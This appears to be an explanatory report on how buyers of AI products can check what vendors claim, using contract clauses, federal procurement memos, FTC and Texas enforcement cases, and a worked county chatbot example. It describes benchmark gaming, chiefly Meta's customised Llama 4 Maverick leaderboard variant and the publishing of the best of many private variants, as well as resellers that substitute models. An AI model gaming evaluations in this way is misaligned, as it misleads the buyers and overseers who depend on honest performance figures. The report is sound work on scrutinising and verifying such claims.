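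An entire-agreement clause, also called a merger or integration clause, states that the signed contract is the complete deal and replaces all earlier proposals, presentations and marketing. If the contract does not include the RFP response, the buyer generally can't enforce the answers in it as contractual promises. The insurer could spend a month scoring a vendor's answers, choose the vendor because of them and then sign a contract that doesn't bind the vendor to them.

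The buyer may still have a claim for misrepresentation if a false statement of fact persuaded it to sign. "We tested this version on 2,000 insurance questions" is a statement of fact, while "This is the best assistant on the market" is probably puffery, the legal term for vague praise that no reasonable buyer would take literally. To limit misrepresentation claims, Morgan Lewis advises vendors to include wording that discourages the customer from relying on the response, so an insurer may receive a persuasive answer with a disclaimer attached.

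The effect of such wording varies by country. In England, an ordinary entire-agreement clause usually does not block a claim for misrepresentation, and a vendor cannot exclude liability for its own fraud. US states differ on whether a buyer that has agreed not to rely on earlier statements can still sue over them. The insurer needs a lawyer who knows the law that governs its contract.

Vendors have good reasons not to want the whole response in the contract. Aber Law Firm argues that the response's sales language invites lawsuits, and that making different promises to each customer makes it harder to account for revenue from a standard product. As a compromise, the firm suggests rewriting any commitment that really matters to the deal as "a precise, testable obligation" and putting that in the contract. This is usually better for the buyer too, since a court would struggle to enforce "highly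 accurate" even if the contract contained it.

### A promise the insurer can test

A testable promise needs at least a number, a test, a date and a remedy. The insurer could replace "The assistant provides high accuracy" with something like the following.

| Element | What the contract could require |
|---|---|
| Number | The assistant states the correct deadline in at least 97% of its answers |
| Test | 1,000 questions drawn at random from last month's real customer questions, graded by two claims handlers |
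| Date | Once before launch and then in the first week of every month |
| Remedy | No launch until it passes; after launch, 20% off the monthly fee for each failed test, and a right to leave after two failures in a row |

The sample should be large enough for a good assistant to pass and a bad one to fail. An assistant that is right 98% of the time will pass this test about 99 times in 100, while one that is right 95% of the time will almost never pass. An assistant that is right exactly the promised 97% of the time would pass only slightly more than half the time, so a careful vendor will promise a little less than it expects to deliver.

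Such a promise is also evidence, because it costs a bad vendor more than a good one. Suppose the monthly fee is $50,000, so each failed test costs the vendor $10,000. A vendor whose assistant is right 98% of the time would lose about $100 a month on average. At 95%, it would lose almost $10,000 every month until the insurer left. A vendor that knows its error rate and still signs has therefore given the insurer evidence about the product that a claim of "high accuracy" could not provide.

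The signature is weaker evidence if the vendor has never measured the assistant's error rate, since it may be signing out of optimism. A start-up that badly needs a famous customer might also accept terms it expects to break. A refusal to sign doesn't show that the assistant is bad, because some errors may come from mistakes in the insurer's own policy library. The parties can exclude questions for which the library is wrong.

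The remedy also doesn't repair the harm. If a customer loses a $30,000 claim because of a wrong deadline, a $10,000 discount for the insurer doesn't help that customer. The insurer should still run the test before launch, when a failure would only delay the launch.

### What US agencies have to ask for

The US government has written some of these ideas into its rules for buying AI. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only large language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explained how to do this in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memo applies to new purchases from December 11, 2025, but not to national security systems.

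For each purchase, an agency must request at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses
- "Model, System, and/or Data Cards"
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles

A data card describes a dataset much as a model card describes a model. Because of the words "and/or", a vendor can apparently meet the minimum with one of the three cards, and according to the memo, few vendors produce all three. An agency buying a chatbot for benefit claims might therefore receive only a model card, with nothing about the chatbot's search, filters or instructions. Under the memo, these cards are also expected to come from the model's developer, who may know nothing about the chatbot.

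An agency can also request the items on the memo's optional list, which include the standing instructions given to the model, the methods and results of bias tests, and any filters or fine-tuning that a vendor added to someone else's model. These items would cover much of what a buyer needs to know about the assembled product. But OMB acknowledges that agencies often buy through resellers, and that what they learn then depends on whether the developer is willing to cooperate.

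The memo is stronger on contract terms. It advises agencies to state explicitly that the relevant requirements are material to eligibility and payment, which makes it easier to end the contract if a vendor breaks a requirement and refuses to correct the problem. Without that statement, a vendor could argue that a missing document was a minor lapse that didn't justify termination.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turned the memo into contract text in May. It tells purchasing staff to include minimum accuracy thresholds in their requirements and calls for tests of accuracy, bias and security before a system is used. Its standard clause requires vendors to document each system's capabilities, limits and known risks, and to give advance notice of important changes. If a vendor breaks the clause and doesn't fix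 the problem in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend some functions or pursue termination.

However, the clause contains no accuracy figure. The vendor warrants that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual outputs, a promise it could keep even if its system made many mistakes. The department therefore has to write an accuracy threshold into the requirements for each purchase. The policy also does not cover the contracts under which outside organisations manage and operate the department's sites.

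### Who checks the vendor's answers?

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Hickok (2026) objects that M-26-04 lets vendors assess themselves. The memo sets no minimum level of detail for the cards, so a vendor can comply with generic answers. It also doesn't require independent evaluation, and it relies on benchmark scores that vendors can raise by tuning their models to the tests. When users report a false or biased answer, the complaint may go only to the vendor.

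Hickok also criticises the treatment of existing contracts, which agencies must change only "to the extent practicable". Most leading developers already had government contracts when the memo came out, so the rules did not initially cover many of the models in use. The memo does tell agencies to change a contract before using an option to extend it, but a long contract could run for years before then.

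Hickok leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had pressed OMB for stricter rules, so she is not a neutral observer. The gap may also be smaller than it looks. She notes that an earlier OMB memo on buying AI, which M-26-04 complements, does require independent evaluation. But her main point is right about the minimum package, because all four items come from the vendor or the developer and the memo doesn't require anyone else to check them.

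An AI clause that the General Services Administration (GSA) issued for its own contracts, effective October 19, 2026, partly answers this criticism. The GSA arranges contracts that many federal agencies use. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may run automated tests of a model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend its use at any time. Vendors have seven days to report a material change that makes outputs noticeably more biased or less truthful, or that weakens safeguards.

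In other ways, the clause requires less of vendors than earlier drafts did. The phrase "unbiased AI principles" is mostly gone. In August, the privacy group EPIC and three other organisations had called those requirements ill-defined (EPIC, 2026). Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually and acknowledge uncertainty. This is more realistic than a promise that a model will always be truthful, but harder to enforce. If a model gives a false answer, the government has to show that the vendor's efforts were unreasonable, whereas with a 97% threshold it would only have to count the false answers.

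According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, including those that users accept by clicking a button. Contractors must report a material violation within 72 hours and pass the clause on to subcontractors that do certain AI work with government data. A formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording may change again. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

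### Penalties for false claims

A buyer whose contract leaves out the vendor's claims may still get some help from consumer protection law. It can cover ordinary claims about accuracy, whereas the rules on false statements by frontier developers mostly concern catastrophic risk. Two US cases show how regulators have handled accuracy claims. Both concerned marketing, not RFP responses, but sales staff may well copy an advertised figure into a proposal.

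Workado sold a tool that was supposed to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as over 98% accurate across all types of AI-generated text. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), testing showed about 53% accuracy on non-academic text, little better than a coin toss.

The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing text. The tool might therefore have done well on student essays, and a buyer who asked only "How accurate is it?" would have missed the problem. The buyer would have done better to ask "How accurate is it on texts like ours, and what did you test it on?"

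The FTC gave the order final approval in a 3-0 vote on August 28, 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. It must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and send the FTC compliance reports. The provisions in the FTC's analysis don't require the company to pay anything. Because the case settled, the allegations were not proven. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) says the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing, which leaves vendors some room to argue about what evidence they need.

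Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a product that summarises patients' condition and treatment for staff. At least four major Texas hospitals gave the company patient data in real time. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is a false or misleading output. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with the company after an investigation found it had made deceptive claims about accuracy.

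The advertised figure would be very hard to support. By the rule of three, the company would need to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe hallucination to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. A hospital also can't tell from the figure alone what makes an error severe, or whether the rate is per summary or per statement. If each summary contained 20 statements, one error per 100,000 statements would mean an error in about one of every 5,000 summaries.

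The settlement requires Pieces either to disclose clearly what its metrics mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024). Pieces must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable risks, limits and harmful uses. These duties last five years. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024), but the settlement imposed none.

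Texas considered the advertised rate "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had reported its rate accurately, according to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*. The settlement did not establish the true rate, so a hospital that wants to know how often the product makes serious errors still has to ask for the underlying counts or check a sample of summaries against its own patient records.

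## What goes wrong when one document is used in place of another?

Even if every document in a vendor's package is honest and accurate, a buyer can reach a wrong conclusion by using one to answer a question that only another can answer. Most of these errors come from six mistaken inferences.

### Six mistaken inferences

A buyer who reads that a model refuses harmful requests may conclude that the assistant built on it will too. Any such inference from model to system assumes that nothing the vendor added affects the result. This is sometimes reasonable. If a model can't read Polish, for example, an assistant built on it probably won't be able to either, even if the vendor adds a search of the policy library. The assumption is least reasonable for accuracy and safety, because vendors add instructions, documents and filters to change what the model writes.

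A clean SOC 2 report is evidence about an organisation's controls, but buyers may treat it as evidence that the product works correctly. Suppose an auditor confirms that two engineers approved every change to the insurer's assistant. If both engineers believed that customers have 60 days to file a claim when the policy allows 30, the assistant will give customers the wrong deadline even though the control worked.

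When an AI product moves from testing to use, people usually become involved, and they can make the results better or worse. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time, and a caseworker who relies on it corrects half of its wrong answers but also replaces one in ten of its right answers with a wrong one. The caseworker's advice would be right 86% of the time. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) treats chatbot accuracy and caseworker accuracy as separate quantities, and studies how the first affects the second among caseworkers who advise people on food benefits.

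After a vendor updates its product, an old test result still holds for the old version but may not hold for the new one. Nothing in the report looks wrong, so a buyer can easily rely on it without noticing that the new version needs its own test.

Buyers confuse promises with results when they put both in the same column of a comparison table. One vendor promises that its service will be available 99.9% of the time, and another reports that it measured 99.7% last year. The 99.9% mainly shows what the first vendor is willing to risk paying in refunds, even though it looks better than the measured figure. If the refund for a bad month is small, the vendor may promise 99.9% and deliver 99%.

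An omission can make a product look better or worse than it is. If a report mentions no failures in Spanish, the testers may have found none or may not have tested in Spanish. A vendor that describes no defences against hidden instructions may have good ones that it keeps secret. Authors could remove much of this doubt. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* suggests that a public document should state what kind of information it withholds, why, and who may review it, and should distinguish withheld results from tests that nobody ran.

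Buyers often make several of these inferences at once. Someone who uses last year's model card to predict how today's assistant will serve real customers is reasoning from the model to the system, from an old version to the current one, and from test results to real use. If each inference independently had an 80% chance of holding, all three would hold about half the time.

### Llama 4 Maverick

On April 5, 2025, Meta released two models for anyone to download, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. In its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta praised Maverick's performance relative to its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". LMArena, since renamed Arena, is a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A model's Elo score rises as it wins votes. The experimental version ranked second, but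 people could not download it.

LMArena said on April 8 that Meta's interpretation of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version wrote longer answers in these comparisons, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

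The Decoder notes that many models on the leaderboard have nearly the same score, so the drop in rank may exaggerate the difference. Longer and better formatted answers probably explain only part of the difference, because the experimental version fell only from second place to fifth when LMArena adjusted for style.

Meta had partly disclosed the variant, calling it experimental in the announcement and in its name on the leaderboard. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that the leaderboard's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. But anyone who took 1417 as the score of the downloadable model was wrong. Yann LeCun, who was about to leave his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell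 a researcher like me what to do*. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, had denied a separate accusation that Meta trained its models on test questions.

A developer can also get a misleading score without special tuning, by testing many variants and publishing the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 variants that Meta tested privately on the leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. If 27 variants were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Arena's *Our response* rejects the paper's charge of favouritism on the grounds that any developer may test as many variants as the site has capacity for. That reply addresses fairness between companies, but the best of 27 scores would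 be too high even if every company could test that many.

The leaderboard has since tightened its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a developer that wants a public score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if it finds a difference. It also marks the score as preliminary until enough visitors have voted on the released version. This is the better safeguard because those votes amount to a new test, while the written confirmation is only a self-report.

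### Is the tested system the one in use?

Arena could test the released Maverick because Meta had published it. Most commercial models run on the provider's own computers, where outsiders can't make this comparison. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, writes in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) that even if a laboratory tests a model with tools that are open to everyone, "no outsider can confirm it is the same system they are using". Tang adds that the "Model 4.5" people use today might be a different model tomorrow.

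There is evidence that this happens in one part of the market. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They checked 24 offerings from three popular resellers with a method that estimates a model's identity from its answers, and 11 failed. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own interface and about 37% through the resellers. A failed check does not prove that a reseller substituted another model, and a pass has limited value because the reseller could switch models the following week. A vendor that buys directly from Google is much less likely to have this problem.

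Buyers can run such checks themselves, but the checks make mistakes. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes one that measures how typical each answer is of the claimed model. Its false alarm rate was never above 6.9% on 26 honest services. A buyer who ran it every month at that rate would have about a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. When a provider used a substitute model for one answer in ten, the check detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The check also needs a copy of the claimed model for comparison, which rules out most commercial models. *AgentProv* (2026) notes that a provider's standing instructions can cause text-based checks to flag honest providers. Its check looks instead at which tools the model chooses to use.

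Tang would rather have providers supply the proof, in three steps. First, they would include a hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file is altered, in the name of each version they deploy, and would run the model so that the same request always gives the same answer. Second, they would run the system card's tests inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read, and keep complete transcripts. Third, they would place an exact copy of the deployed system in escrow, to be opened under conditions fixed in advance, for example once public models are more capable in every area of risk. Outsiders could then check the hash and the transcripts.

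The escrow protects the provider's secrets, but it might not open until years after a buyer has to decide. Tang suggests using cryptographic proofs in the meantime to show that a hidden model produced a particular answer. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes current methods of this kind as orders of magnitude slower.

The enclave step has already worked in a pilot, which Google DeepMind announced on August 27 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it worked. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with confidential questions about weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers. The chip encrypted everything in memory and signed a hash of the software it was running. Engineers call this signature an attestation,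 but it is not an examiner's opinion. Each side could check the signature before sending in its material, so AVERI never saw the model's parameters and Google never saw the questions.

Testers still had to trust Google a good deal, because it owned the model, ran the cloud and supplied the service that verified the chip's signature. Google also found it too difficult to run the model using only open-source code, so AVERI could not inspect everything. More importantly for a buyer, the enclave showed only what ran during the test, not whether the same model answered customers afterwards.

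Schnabl and colleagues designed a system to make that connection. After the audit, a second enclave serves the model to users, but only if its hash matches the audited one. Each answer comes with a signed record that links it to the question, the model and the audit result. Their prototype cost $5.80 to process 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip, and it produced fewer than two tokens a second. Newer chips should remove most of this extra cost, since Trask and colleagues put the overhead of their enclave at less than 5%. But matching the model isn't enough for most buyers, because a vendor could keep the audited model and change its instructions or the documents it searches.

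### A county buys a chatbot

Suppose a county wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about food, medical and cash benefits in English and Spanish. The county and its vendor are invented, but the task is difficult in practice. In June 2026, the best model on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) correctly answered 71.7% of questions about SNAP, the US food benefits programme. By October, the top score was 76.93%, but Vals AI had revised the test, so the improvement may not all come from the model. Spanish is a particular weakness. Rutgers University's *Online Barriers to Food Assistance* reports that 11 of 56 SNAP websites had a chatbot and four of those supported Spanish. New Jersey State Policy Lab (2024) found that some chatbots could not interpret simple questions in Spanish.

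The county's vendor built its chatbot on another company's model and forwards that company's model card, which includes safety tests. The vendor's system card describes release 2.3 of the chatbot, including the documents it searches, the questions it passes to staff, and a rule that it can open only the logged-in resident's file. In its evaluation report, the vendor states that release 2.3 answered 92% of 1,000 benefits questions correctly, but doesn't break down the result by language. A SOC 2 Type 2 report covers the service that stores residents' records. In its RFP response, the vendor describes its encryption and its rules for referring cases. It also promises high accuracy, equal service for everyone, 30 days' notice before it changes the model, and delivery of release 2.3.

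In the table, "support" means the county could reasonably rely on the document for that claim, and "partial" means the document makes the claim more likely but leaves an important gap.

| Claim | Model card | System card | Evaluation report | Security review | RFP response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot answers correctly in English and Spanish | None | None | Partial | None | None |
| The developer tested the base model for safety | Support | Partial | None | None | None |
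| The vendor encrypts residents' records | None | Partial | None | Support | Partial |
| The chatbot won't reveal another resident's data | None | Partial | None | Partial | None |
| The vendor must give notice before it changes the model | None | None | None | Partial | Support |
| The chatbot refers hard cases to staff | None | Partial | None | None | Partial |
| The chatbot serves all groups equally well | None | None | None | None | None |
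| The vendor will deliver the version it tested | None | Partial | Partial | None | Partial |

Only three of the 40 cells show full support. One is for the RFP response on the claim that the vendor will give notice of changes. Giving notice is a duty, so the vendor can promise it, but the county still has to get the promise into the contract. The security review partially supports the same claim because the auditor checked that the vendor records every change, and the vendor could hardly give notice of changes it didn't record.

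Several partial marks in the same row don't necessarily add up to full support. The three documents that name release 2.3 all come from the vendor, so all three could be wrong if its staff confused two releases. The two partial marks for data leaks are more independent, since the vendor described the restriction on files and an outside auditor tested access controls. But nobody tried to get around either one with hidden instructions. The county could test this with files for invented residents, though even if 300 attempts caused no leak, the failure rate could still be about 1%.

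The vendor promised equal service, but none of the documents supports that claim. Another grader might score a few cells differently, for instance by giving the model card partial credit on this claim for its bias tests. Those tests covered only the model and did not involve benefits.

### What the county's own test changes

The vendor's 92% is well above the best score on Vals AI's test. The vendor's questions may have been easier, or searching the county's documents may help a lot. To find out, the county's staff randomly choose 100 recent questions from residents in English and 100 in Spanish. They put these to release 2.3, and bilingual caseworkers grade the answers.

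The chatbot gets 93 answers right in English and 78 in Spanish. The 15-point gap has a 95% interval of about 5 to 25 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true gap could be modest or very large. On these results, a resident who asks in Spanish is about three times as likely to get a wrong answer.

The vendor may still have reported its 92% honestly. If the chatbot is right 93% of the time in English and 78% in Spanish, a test with 14 English questions for every Spanish one would give 92%. In a county where four in ten questions are in Spanish, the same chatbot would be right 87% of the time. If the vendor used a mostly English set of questions, the 92% can support a claim about accuracy on that set, but not the claim that the chatbot answers correctly in Spanish. The county's result is direct evidence against any claim that the chatbot serves English and Spanish speakers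 equally well.

The test doesn't show why the gap exists. Spanish speakers may have asked harder questions, for example about households whose members have different immigration statuses. Staff could translate the 22 questions that the chatbot got wrong in Spanish and ask them in English. They should also ask them again in Spanish, because some of the wrong answers may have been chance. If the chatbot does much better in English than in this second Spanish round, language is probably the cause. Residents are getting wrong answers whatever the cause, but the vendor needs to know it to fix the problem.

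The contract should set a separate minimum for each language. An overall minimum of 90% would not protect Spanish speakers, because with four in ten questions in Spanish, a chatbot could reach it with 98% in English and 78% in Spanish. A limit on the gap alone would also be a mistake, since the vendor could meet it by getting worse in English. The term could read as follows:

> The chatbot must correctly answer at least 90% of 400 recent English questions from residents and at least 90% of 400 recent Spanish ones. The county will run this test on the release it is about to use, before launch and after every model change. If the chatbot fails in either language, county staff will answer questions in that language, at the vendor's expense, until it passes.

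With 400 questions, a chatbot that is right 93% of the time would pass in a given language about 99 times in 100, and one that is right 87% of the time would pass about 4 times in 100.

Equal service also involves more than language. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added the same questions to the end of 8,011 real chatbot conversations and compared two models' answers across groups of users. The questions about benefits contained every fact needed to decide eligibility, so the answers should not have depended on who was asking. Both models still tended to answer some questions differently depending on the user's gender or ethnicity. With so many conversations, even a tiny shift can be statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that many residents would get a different answer, and both models are now old. But the county's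 comparison of English and Spanish could not detect such a difference. To look for one, the county could ask residents of different ages and backgrounds to put the same 50 cases in their own words.

### Which changes should reopen which document?

The county's result applies to release 2.3 with the documents loaded that day. Each record should therefore name the exact versions of the other records it depends on. The county's test report might state that on October 14 staff tested release 2.3, described in the September 30 system card, with the October 1 benefit rules. The system card would name the dated version of the base model, so readers could find the right model card. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* also recommends that every record have an owner and a revision history that notes what changed.

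With these references, the county can work out which documents a change affects.

| What changes | What to reopen | What usually still holds |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor switches to another base model | The model card, system card and evaluation report, and the security review if the supplier is new | Most of the vendor's own security controls |
| The vendor rewrites the chatbot's instructions | The system card and evaluation report | The model card and security review |
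| The county loads new benefit rules | The system card's list of documents, and test questions that the new rules affect | The model card, security review and contract |
| The chatbot can now submit forms for residents | The system card, evaluation report, security review and contract | The model card |
| The vendor moves records to another cloud company | The security review, system card and any contract terms on storage | The model card and most accuracy results |
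| Graders adopt a stricter scoring rule | The evaluation report, since old and new scores are not comparable | Everything else |

The case in the third row will be common because, as Vals AI observes, SNAP rules change constantly. A chatbot can become less accurate when the law changes, even if nobody has modified it.

Version numbers help only if people update them honestly. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a stronger method for agencies that use AI to evaluate grant applications. The agency signs a public list of hashes for the approved model, scoring guide, prompt template and software, and stores it in a log that reveals any later changes. An outside verifier then compares the list with what is running. The county probably can't get this from a vendor that rents its model from someone else. It could instead rerun 50 fixed questions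 every month and ask the vendor to explain any sudden change in the answers.

### One document instead of five?

Separate documents create work for the vendor and cost money to maintain. They also repeat each other and can confuse readers who don't know where to look. A busy county official might prefer a single document, and a small vendor might update one long report more reliably than five short ones.

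In a combined report, a change to one part can make another part wrong without anyone noticing. If the vendor replaces the base model and edits only the first chapter, the 92% result in the fourth chapter will still look current. Keeping a separate date and version for each result can avoid this, but the report is then several separate records in one document. A combined report also can't replace the security review, because the auditor's opinion covers only the auditor's own report.

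A more ambitious alternative is the safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes as a report that uses organised reasoning and evidence to show that a system is safe enough for the setting where it will be used. Safety cases are already common in aviation and other industries where failures can kill. The county's vendor would have to start from a claim such as "Residents can safely rely on this chatbot for questions about benefits", divide it into smaller claims and attach evidence to each. The result would explain how the evidence fits together, which none of the five documents does. It would also make Spanish harder for the vendor to overlook, since a claim about Spanish speakers would need its own evidence.

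But someone arguing that a product is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. A well-organised argument can also make a weak test look more convincing. Developers have not yet agreed on a template for these arguments. A safety case therefore works best when it points to separate records and someone other than the vendor checks each step. For the county, this could be a two-page list of the eight claims, each with the dated record that supports it. The claim of equal service would have no record beside it, and the vendor would have to supply evidence or admit that it has none.
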